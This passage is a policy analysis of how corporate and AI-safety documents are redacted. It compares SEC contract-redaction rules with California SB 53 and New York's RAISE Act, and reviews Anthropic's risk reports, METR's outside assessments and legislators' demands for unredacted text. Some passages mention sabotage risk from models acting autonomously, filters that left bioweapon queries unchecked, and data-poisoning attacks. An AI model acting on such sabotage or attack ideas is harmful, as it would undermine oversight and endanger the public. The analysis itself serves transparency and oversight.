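2. It sends the SEC a written application with one complete copy of the contract, identifying the confidential passages.
3. In the application, it names the exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act that it relies on and explains how the exemption applies. It justifies the length of time for which it wants secrecy, and explains in detail why investors don't need the information. It also consents to the SEC sharing the text with other government bodies and Congress.
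4. Staff review the application. If they doubt that the missing text is immaterial, they raise this with the company, and if the two sides can't agree, they ask for an amended application and an amended filing. They also ask for a narrower redaction if the company has removed more than it really treats as confidential.
5. Staff grant or deny the application in an order, which they publish alongside the company's filings. The company can ask the Commission itself to review a denial.

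The SEC keeps the redacted text secret at least until it decides on the company's request for confidentiality. If it grants the request, its order keeps the text secret for a limited period, which can be up to ten years according to *Material Contract Redactions and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Hughes, Smith and Walton, 2023). When an order is about to expire and the contract is still material, the company can publish the full text or apply for an extension. A short form is enough if the SEC first issued the order less than three years earlier. For an older order, the company must justify the redactions in full again and submit another complete copy of the contract.

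Under this procedure, someone outside the company reads every redacted passage before agreeing that the public doesn't need it. The company must also revisit the redactions periodically, which suits commercial secrets because most lose their value over time. For example, a price that would help a competitor this year may no longer be useful to one in 2033.

The SEC still accepts these applications, and they remain the only option for a few kinds of filing, but most companies now use a simpler procedure.

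### Redacting without permission

New rules that let companies redact material contracts without applying first took effect on 2 April 2019, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2019). The main one is Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook on what companies must disclose. A company that uses it doesn't have to send the SEC an unredacted copy or explain its redactions when it files.

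At first, a company could redact a term only if the term was not material and publishing it would probably cause the company competitive harm. The regulator dropped the second condition less than two years later because of a Supreme Court case about food-stamp data. The *Argus Leader*, a newspaper in South Dakota, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from the national food-stamp programme. Lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because disclosure was unlikely to cause the shops substantial competitive harm.

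In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential business information doesn't require proof of substantial competitive harm. Information qualifies at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, according to the law firm Troutman (2020). In November 2020, the SEC changed its test for redacting exhibits to match the ruling. The amendment was in a release about private share offerings, and Cooley PubCo (2020), a law firm's blog, described it as "buried" there.

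A company may now redact a term if it is:

- not material; and
- the type of information that the company treats as private or confidential.

The second condition is easy to meet. A company that never discloses its rent could redact it from a lease, even if no competitor could use the figure. Materiality is therefore the only serious limit on what a company can redact.

The marking rules are stricter than those in the AI laws. According to Troutman, the company must note in its exhibit index that it has omitted parts of the document, state prominently on the first page that the omitted information meets both conditions, and mark each omission with brackets. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't expressly require a mark at each gap, but the explanation they require should tell readers more than the SEC's first-page statement. That statement can be identical on every exhibit, so investors may have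 to guess what a company removed.

### How staff check a redaction

SEC staff can ask a company for the complete exhibit and for its analysis of why each redacted term is immaterial and confidential. They don't need a subpoena or any suspicion of wrongdoing to ask, and the company must supply both promptly. If the analysis doesn't support a redaction, the SEC can require the company to refile the exhibit with that text restored.

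According to the law firm Skadden (2024), a company usually sends the SEC the complete exhibit, asks it under Rule 83 to protect the exhibit from public disclosure, and asks it to return or destroy the copy afterwards. If staff have doubts after reading the exhibit, they may send a letter asking the company to justify the extent of its redactions.

A company selling shares to the public for the first time has a strong reason to cooperate with SEC staff, because it can't complete the sale until its registration statement takes effect. The SEC publishes its letters and the companies' replies, normally no sooner than 20 business days after it finishes a review. Other companies and their lawyers can then see which redactions staff questioned and learn how they apply the test for redactions.

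Under the newer procedure, staff see the complete text of an exhibit only if they choose to ask about it. This is a weakness because a company can reasonably hope that they won't ask.

| | SEC, with permission | SEC, without permission (since 2019) | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the redaction before publication | SEC staff, who may require changes | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the developer |
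| Regulator's access to the original | Comes with the application | On request | No express right |
| Explanation to the regulator | Detailed | Detailed, on request | None required |
| Explanation to the public | The gap and the separate filing | The gap and a standard statement | The kind of information missing and the reason |
| Important information | The company must publish it | The company must publish it | The developer may redact it on any of five grounds |
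| Time limit | Set in the order | None | None |

### Why companies redact

Secrecy can protect a company from its competitors, but it can also hide bad news from its investors. Researchers have found evidence of both.

The kinds of company that redact suggest that competition is one motive. Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, found that companies were more likely to redact in a competitive industry, and less likely when they were issuing long-term debt, a time when lenders want information. *New Entrants and Contract Redaction* (2026) used US Census data to count new firms in each industry and found that established companies redacted more when more new firms entered. We would not expect either result if companies redacted only to mislead investors. Verrecchia and Weber also found more redaction among companies that were losing money, which is harder to interpret because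 these companies may have more to fear from competitors or more to hide.

Bao, Kim and Su (2022), in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, tried to separate the two motives by comparing applications for permission to redact with short interest, the amount that investors are betting on a fall in a company's share price. They used "residual" short interest, roughly the part that a company's ordinary characteristics don't explain. A high figure suggests that well-informed investors expect trouble.

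The researchers reported on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2022) that companies that applied when residual short interest was high went on to have worse profits and share performance. These companies also accounted for most of the increased risk of a share-price crash in the following year. Companies that applied when short interest was low did better afterwards. The researchers concluded that the first group was hiding bad news and the second was protecting valuable secrets. Short interest is only an indirect sign of motive, and some companies in the first group must have had real secrets too, but the difference is hard to explain if every company was redacting for the reason it gave.

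A company may also want to keep information from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. Su's *Tax-Related Disclosure Costs* reports that companies facing tougher IRS scrutiny were more likely to redact their contracts. The link was stronger for companies with foreign subsidiaries or uncertain tax positions. The IRS uses public filings to help decide whom to examine, so a redaction can reduce the chance that it notices something.

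### What redactions cost investors

Verrecchia and Weber used share trading to measure the downside of redaction. Dealers risk trading with someone who knows more than they do, and they protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Verrecchia and Weber found that when companies redacted exhibits, the part of the gap that reflects this risk grew, investors traded the shares less, and the market became less able to absorb large trades.

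Redactions could do more harm when a company first sells shares to the public, because investors know so little about it and the registration statement is often their first chance to learn more. Boone, Floros and Johnson studied 2,199 companies that went public between 1996 and 2011. Their summary, *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016), describes a trade-off in which an SEC order protects a company's secrets from competitors but keeps investors from seeing details that could affect the value of the shares.

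These studies don't directly test whether the redacted terms were immaterial, as the SEC's rules require. *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) presents two tests of this. The paper uses filings with material contracts from January 2007 to April 2019 and compares redacted contracts with complete ones.

The first test measured how quickly the share price reflected the company's news over the 253 trading days (about a year) after a filing. If the redacted terms didn't matter to investors, the speed should be similar after redacted and unredacted filings. Prices adjusted significantly more slowly after redacted filings, as if investors were waiting for information they would otherwise have had.

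The second test covered trading by insiders, who could know the missing terms. Insiders bought and sold significantly more shares just after the company filed a redacted contract than after it filed a complete one. If the hidden terms were unimportant, knowing them would have given insiders no reason to trade more.

Both results are averages, so they don't show that any particular redaction was improper. Companies that redact may also differ in ways that slow down their share prices, for example because their technology is hard to understand. Thompson and colleagues conclude only that at least some redacted information matters to investors.

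This finding is more troubling because companies needed the SEC's permission to redact when they made almost all of these filings. SEC staff had the full contracts and a written argument for each redaction, yet information that mattered to investors still stayed out of public view. This may be partly because a company had to show that a term was important enough to help a competitor but not important enough to interest an investor, and few terms meet both conditions. The SEC removed that contradiction in 2020 by dropping the competitive-harm condition, but companies still have the strongest incentive to redact the most important terms.

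### What changed after 2019

Companies redacted 23% more often once they no longer needed permission, according to SMU Cox. Companies with high profits, heavy research spending or many contracts to file were the most likely to start redacting.

This increase doesn't prove that companies abused the new rule, because applying had taken time and legal fees, and some companies had probably been publishing terms they were entitled to redact. The change in insider trading is stronger evidence. Thompson and colleagues found that the extra insider trading after redacted filings grew once the SEC reduced its oversight, which suggests companies had begun to redact more valuable information. But the delay in share prices did not get noticeably worse.

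According to Santa Clara University, Kim, who co-wrote the bad-news study, was also concerned that the 2019 change ended the SEC's vetting of each request. Prior review clearly didn't catch everything, but the later figures suggest it restrained companies. The threat of a letter from SEC staff seems to have been a weaker restraint.

### Redactions in Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic came under these rules when it applied to sell shares on Nasdaq. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced that the registration had not yet taken effect. It filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November.

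*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail the 33 exhibits that came with the first filing. They include the company's charter, office leases, a lease for computer chips, and financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom. Large parts of the commercial agreements are missing. Bracketed asterisks mark each gap, with a reference to Item 601(b)(10)(iv).

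The Broadcom agreement shows how much a redacted contract can still disclose. Broadcom agrees to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, but the rate is 13% for those issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Elsewhere in the exhibits, Anthropic withheld the price of each "pod" of chips. That looks like a sensible use of the rule, because investors can see how much Anthropic may owe and at what interest rate, while a competitor negotiating for the same chips can't see the unit price.

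Other redactions are harder to call immaterial. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and that Anthropic redacted the targets. An investor might well want to know whether Anthropic is likely to meet them. Anthropic also redacted several conversion prices, which determine how many new shares a lender or investor receives and therefore how much other shareholders' stakes shrink. Anthropic might argue that the rest of the prospectus gives investors enough information about both subjects. SEC staff can ask for the full text to test that argument, and their letters should eventually show whether they did.

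Anthropic can't fully control what becomes public about its contracts, because the other party may disclose the terms. When SpaceX filed to sell shares in May 2026, its documents showed that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for computing power (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic hadn't yet published its own filing.

The exhibits that Rijo lists include no safety frameworks or reports on a model's risks. This rule therefore lets SEC staff demand the full text of Anthropic's chip lease, but not the text that Anthropic redacts from the documents it publishes under SB 53.

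### How far the SEC's approach suits safety documents

The 2019 rule and the state AI laws both let the company decide first what to redact, but only the SEC has a right to see the original. The state laws could easily add this right, since the developer already has to keep the unredacted text and could send a copy with little effort.

A state office could also use the power thoroughly more easily than the SEC, which receives contracts from thousands of companies and can't examine them all. The state office would deal with only a few developers, each publishing one safety framework and a few transparency reports a year, so two or three qualified people could read every redacted passage. They might be hard to find, because judging whether a testing method is really secret requires technical knowledge that a lawyer reviewing contracts doesn't need.

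Adopting the SEC's ban on redacting material information would change the state laws more, because they don't limit trade-secret redactions in the public interest. Under a similar rule for safety documents, a developer could redact only information that wouldn't really change a reader's view of the danger. The hypothetical developer that hid how many volunteers produced workable biological plans would have to publish the number, even if it somehow counted as a trade secret.

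But applying that rule to every ground for redaction would be a mistake. The SEC can insist on publication because the worst result is usually that a company loses money. If the important fact is the exact laboratory step that a model explains well, publishing it could help someone kill people. A materiality rule would best suit trade-secret redactions, and regulators would need to handle dangerous details separately.

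AI regulators could not simply adopt the SEC's materiality standard, which is based on what matters to a reasonable investor's financial decisions. Suppose a model's safeguards fail in 30% of tests involving dangerous pathogens. If customers don't care and no law stops the release, the failure rate might barely affect the company's value. Most of the people at risk from a catastrophe would not own shares in the company, so the standard would have to be based on what matters to them.

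The biggest difference is that developers write their safety documents for publication, while companies negotiate contracts for their own purposes. The company that files a contract can't rewrite it for publication, so a reader who sees a bracket knows that it replaces real text. SEC-style powers could restore a sentence redacted from a safety document, but not an awkward fact that the developer never included.

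Regulators would also find it harder to tell whether such powers were working. Thompson and colleagues could detect important redactions from share prices and insiders' trades, because people with money at stake react to information. The risk of a catastrophe has no daily market price, so an outsider would usually learn that a developer had hidden something important only from an employee, an independent test or an accident.

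Hughes and colleagues suggest that a clearly marked redaction could attract hackers by signaling that a company has something valuable. A marked redaction in an AI developer's section on protecting model weights could have the same effect. The extra danger is probably small, because attackers already know that the weights are valuable, and a developer could reduce it by describing the missing text in general terms.

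## What developers have redacted so far

Of the redactions in AI safety documents, outsiders have examined Anthropic's most closely. They appear in its risk reports and in outside reviews of its work, which the state redaction rules probably don't govern.

### Published safety frameworks

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and the risk that a model sabotages work or escapes control. It also covers how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

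Anthropic said the framework would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". It didn't name the others, but the EU Code is an obvious candidate because Anthropic has signed it. If Anthropic used one public document for both, European readers would get the whole published text instead of a summary. Anthropic could also remove less from it, because the Code's "sensitive commercial information" is not one of California's five grounds for redaction.

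Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as a voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework. Anthropic presents the two together on its website, but their legal effects differ. SB 53 penalises a large frontier developer for breaking its "frontier AI framework", and Anthropic can argue that this term refers only to the compliance framework. For the same reason, California's redaction rules cover the compliance framework but probably not what Anthropic publishes under its voluntary policy.

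Most other leading developers had also published frameworks before SB 53 took effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, usually in words rather than numbers. Microsoft, for example, rated a model's weapons risk as high if the model gave "a meaningful uplift" to a moderately skilled person trying to make a known weapon. A competitor learns almost nothing from that sentence, so Microsoft had no reason to redact it. But an outsider can't check whether a model has crossed the threshold without knowing how much uplift is "meaningful".

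METR notes that xAI relied on quantitative benchmarks more than most companies did. But xAI described them as thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which doesn't commit it to using them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reached a similar judgment about newer frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

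| Company | Framework on METR's list, December 2025 | Index grade for safety frameworks | Index grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | B- |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | D |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not graded | Not graded |
| Mistral | No | F | D- |

The information-sharing grade combines ten indicators, such as whether a company publishes its system prompts, reports serious incidents and supports safety regulation. None of the index's 37 indicators covers the number of redactions or the reasons for them, so a company could redact heavily and still score well.

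Mistral came last overall, and the Future of Life Institute told it to publish a full safety framework. The EU Code doesn't always require a signatory to publish even a summary, so this doesn't prove that Mistral broke its commitments under the Code. Mistral also didn't answer the index's survey, so its F may partly reflect how little it discloses. Graders couldn't credit safety work they couldn't see.

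### Redactions in Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the danger that the models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic said it redacted some passages from the public version because they would directly increase the risk of misuse. It removed others because they were commercially sensitive and, it judged, publishing them would benefit the public too little to justify disclosure.

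The misuse reason closely matches the public-safety ground in SB 53. The commercial reason is looser than the statute because "commercially sensitive" information need not be a trade secret. It is also stricter in one way, because Anthropic committed to weighing secrecy against the value of publication, which neither state law requires.

Anthropic also let two groups outside the project, an internal review team and METR, read all the text it had redacted, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) confirms that METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts.

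For METR's review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared five passages it had redacted from the public version and answered more than two dozen of METR's questions (METR, 2026). In the table of contents of a broader risk report from February 2026, Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with "[Appendix redacted]". The entry falls between a list of protection levels and an appendix on model weight security, which might suggest a security topic, but readers cannot be sure. Such a label alone would not meet SB 53's requirement to describe the character of a redaction and justify it, unless even naming the subject would cause harm.

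METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on whether Anthropic's models could automate research and development. The main problem it found was inadequate evidence, not redaction. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and its summary had counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

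METR's follow-up, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), also drew on a non-public supplement containing an internal review, some monitoring results and a list of the survey questions. Anthropic had kept this material in a separate document, so readers of the public report would have seen no black bars marking its omission.

Anthropic published its next report, *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August 2026. Its table of contents lists "Redaction scope and transparency" among the changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic redacted the public version, but it still contained some damaging admissions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered a large number of contractors' conversations.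 Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed these disclosures in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and thought Anthropic had been free to withhold them. He did so on the assumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

One sentence in the August report shows how a public version can differ from a private one in emphasis. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the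 private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which someone who had read only the public sentence would have had little reason to suspect.

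Even if the state redaction clause doesn't cover the August report, SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk may, because that ban isn't limited to documents the law requires. An enforcer would still have a weak case, because the public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, the company believed the true figure was probably lower, and METR agreed with the company's conclusion about catastrophic risk. The omitted uncertainty was important for judging how quickly AI was advancing, but a court might not consider it material to catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly.

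The redaction clause could apply to a risk report indirectly. Large frontier developers have a duty to summarize catastrophic-risk assessments. If one met that duty by referring readers to a risk report instead of putting the summary in its system card, it would be harder to argue that the report was purely voluntary. The developer would then have to justify redactions in the relevant passages on one of the five grounds. This question doesn't arise for the 2025 pilot, because SB 53 wasn't yet in force.

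### METR's assessment of November 2026

Anthropic's most extensive known redactions are in a document written by METR. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

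METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely. It had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes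 intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

These omissions limit what readers can check. The main public evidence is a composite of benchmark scores, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR judges that the true figure is around two, based partly on evidence it can't show.

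Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters even more for the future because bottlenecks could determine whether the acceleration of AI R&D continues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that redaction. He would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepted them if Anthropic would not have released the report without them.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

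### Would the redactions be lawful under SB 53?

Anthropic told METR that it had aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Trade secrecy fits this reason best among the five grounds in the state laws. A measurement showing which training methods work, or which obstacle most slows research, has commercial value because competitors don't have it. California's definition of a trade secret should cover most of this material, but New York's might exclude a single forecast or a one-off measurement.

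The same reason could also be a safety argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and someone who fears a race between developers might not want to help competitors advance faster. But accepting this as a legal justification would greatly broaden the public-safety ground. The danger would depend on what other companies did with the information, and since nearly every useful discovery in AI could speed up a competitor, developers could redact almost any of them on this ground.

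SB 53's redaction clause didn't apply to METR's assessment, because METR isn't a frontier developer and no law required it to publish its findings. Anthropic's power to redact came from its agreement with METR, so Anthropic didn't have to show that each redaction was necessary.

The public might have learned even less if Anthropic had done the assessment itself and published only a summary under SB 53, because Anthropic could have left out the intermediate measures and forecasts without disclosing the omission. METR's readers at least know that important evidence is missing and what kind.

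### Who controls an outside review

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) presents outside review as a substitute for full publication. The company said it couldn't share everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details about computing power or training, was commercially sensitive. It said it would instead give evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and conclusions. It had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

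The value of this arrangement depends on what the evaluator may publish, and the terms have varied. METR left some material out of the public version of its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR said the omitted material included details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said none of the omissions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

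METR (2026) drafted a summary for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 system card. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under stricter terms, which let Anthropic redact any part of the review or veto it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

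| METR's work | Company's power over the text | Redactions METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Review before publication | Three kinds of detail, with no effect on the conclusions |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 summary, September 2026 | Review and editing, with METR approving the final text | None listed |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Redaction of any part, or a veto | None |
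| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The table doesn't show that broader powers lead to more redaction. Anthropic left Jurkovic and colleagues' misalignment review intact although it could have suppressed it, and made its heaviest cuts to the acceleration assessment, which it had no power to suppress. The subject matter probably explains more of the difference. The misalignment review relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, while the acceleration assessment drew on raw data about how Anthropic improves its models, the information a competitor would most like to have.

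An evaluator may also hesitate to object to redactions. METR acknowledged that criticising them could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny. In an earlier pilot covering several developers, METR set itself a "relatively high bar" for contesting a redaction, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stood by its conclusions but called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the evaluator and to the public.

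A company can also narrow a review before there is anything to redact. Midway through the acceleration assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving its models' capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about this. Readers know about the change only because METR disclosed it.

### Complaints from legislators

The best-documented complaints about incomplete disclosure have come from legislators, who were not enforcing SB 53 or the Code.

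In August 2026, US Representative Greg Casar led a demand for information from Anthropic about security incidents involving its models. Anthropic replied, but Casar's office sent a follow-up letter listing questions the company had not fully answered. For example, Anthropic had not specified which models and period its review of 141,006 test runs covered. The office also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones. The state rules on redacted documents don't apply to these omissions because they were in answers to Congress.

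On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) says Anthropic could instead explain each redaction separately by 4 December.

Anthropic did neither. Its head of UK and Ireland replied on the day of the deadline, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), and gave one reason for all the redactions: the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess. She also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Because Anthropic has seen the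 evidence, its agreement gives the conclusions some support, but it doesn't let anyone else test them.

The redacted passages range from measures of algorithmic progress to forecasts, and the risk of helping a competitor probably differs among them, so a single reason may not be adequate for all of them. Explaining each redaction could have shown whether Anthropic had considered releasing some of the information in a less precise form, such as a range instead of an exact figure.

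Byrne replied the same day. In Byrne (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, he accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still give it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's stated reason is a weaker objection to this narrower request, because competitors would benefit only if the committee leaked or published the text.

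## Whether a redaction can be challenged

Anyone who suspects that a developer has redacted too much under SB 53 or the RAISE Act can complain to the company or the state, but neither law sets out a procedure for reviewing redactions. In practice, the developer's decision stands unless the Attorney General sues.

### Suing over a redaction

The Attorney General could argue that a redaction wasn't "necessary" and that the developer therefore failed to publish "a compliant document". Although a plaintiff usually has to prove a violation, a party relying on an exception usually has to prove that the exception applies. So a court would probably expect the developer to show that the redacted text was a trade secret or fell under another of the five grounds.

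Winning the case might not get the redacted text published. The penalty section in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, provides for a fine but doesn't mention an order to publish. New York's is the same in this respect. In California, the Attorney General could add a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts issue orders against unlawful business practices. New York's Attorney General can seek similar orders, but only against repeated or persistent illegality.

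The Unfair Competition Law also lets people sue if they have lost money or property because of an unlawful practice. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but the act preserves remedies under existing law. A company that bought access to a model after reading a misleadingly redacted report might therefore try to sue. The developer would reply that legislators meant only the Attorney General to enforce SB 53, and it is hard to predict which argument a court would accept.

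### Hattingh's critique and the enacted laws

In September 2025, Hattingh argued that the state bills let developers judge their own trade-secret claims. He said a developer could redact whatever it considered necessary, even if that made the published document incomprehensible, and there was no set process for verifying or contesting the decision. He was writing about drafts, so some of his points need updating.

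| Hattingh's point about the bills | Position in the enacted laws |
|---|---|
| Trade secrecy always outweighs the public's interest in safety information | Still true in both states |
| A developer must justify its redactions, but no rule defines an adequate justification | Still true, although New York's office could make such a rule |
| Officials can request the unredacted text in New York but not in California | No longer true in New York, which dropped this power |
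| Officials have no explicit procedure for contesting a redaction | Still true, although the Attorney General can sue |

New York's law is therefore weaker on this point than the bill Hattingh criticised. But he somewhat overstates developers' freedom to redact. The enacted test of necessity is objective, so a court could reject a developer's opinion that a redaction is necessary.

One of the two changes Hattingh proposes is a public-interest exception. A developer could not redact information as a trade secret if the public needed the information in order to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Other grounds for redaction would remain, so a developer could still remove instructions that would help someone build a weapon.

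The other change is a review procedure:

1. The developer sends its redactions and its reasons to the Attorney General.
2. The Attorney General checks them against the legal standard.
3. If the Attorney General objects, the developer can respond and suggest another way to tell the public what it needs to know.
4. The developer publishes the resulting version.

Hattingh leaves open who has the burden of proof, whether the Attorney General must review every redaction, and whether an independent body should review them instead.

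The exception would make the hypothetical developer publish how many volunteers produced workable biological plans, as would a ban on redacting material information. The developer could probably still redact its prompting method, as long as it told readers enough about the test to interpret the result.

The exception would be harder to apply to a test that a competitor could copy after learning its basic idea. Readers might be unable to judge the test without knowing that idea, but publishing the idea would destroy the secret. The developer could offer to let an independent expert examine the test and publish an opinion, an alternative of the kind the third step allows.

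Hattingh considers the exception more important than the procedure because it would warn developers early that safety information may become public. But he accepts that the exception might change little by itself, since a developer would also decide when it applied. The procedure would do more in the short term, because many doubtful redactions may not protect a trade secret, and an official could reject those under the present wording.

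### The case for leaving the decision to developers

The best argument for deferring to developers is that publication is irreversible. A developer can later restore a sentence it wrongly redacted, but if an official wrongly orders publication, competitors and attackers keep what they have learned.

Whether a redaction can be challenged matters so much to AI companies because trade secrecy is often the only legal protection for their work, as Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*. Copyright doesn't cover a model's weights, because they come from a mathematical process and not a human author. Patents don't cover abstract ideas, such as a description of a new algorithm, and much progress comes from better data and accumulated know-how that nobody could define in a patent application. Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses its legal protection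 once it is published.

Musser also warns that even limited disclosures can help outsiders copy or attack a model. He gives three examples:

- In distillation, a competitor trains a cheaper model on another model's answers.
- In a membership inference attack, someone uses carefully chosen inputs to find out whether particular material was in the training data.
- In data poisoning, someone who knows how a developer collects data plants misleading material where the developer will find it.

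The risks of distillation and data poisoning are a better reason for secrecy about training data than about safety results. Distillation requires access to the model's answers, which customers already have. A statement that safeguards failed in 30% of tests wouldn't help anyone poison a dataset. A detailed account of how the developer detects misuse could help an attacker, but the developer can already redact that under the public-safety ground.

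Officials may also lack the knowledge to judge what is dangerous or commercially valuable. Gauci writes in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that complex AI systems require specialist knowledge that many regulators don't have. He accepts that publication raises valid concerns about reverse engineering and competitive harm. But he recommends having expert panels advise regulators in confidence, as specialist committees do for the EU's medicines regulator, rather than letting companies decide for themselves.

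The threat of forced disclosure could also make developers write less candidly, a problem that neither Musser nor Gauci raises. A safety team that expected an official to publish a frank paragraph about a failed safeguard might leave the paragraph out. The present laws make this easy, especially in California, where a framework can be very general. A strict review procedure could therefore reduce the number of redactions while making the documents less informative. Legislators could limit this effect by specifying what a document must contain, so that leaving out the failed safeguard would be a violation.

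All these arguments apply more strongly to publication than to confidential review. If an official reads a redacted passage and agrees that it should stay secret, competitors learn nothing, provided the state keeps its copy secure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* quotes one of the institute's legal fellows, who argues that AI developers should not control what the public learns about their products. Review by an official would address that objection without making every secret public.

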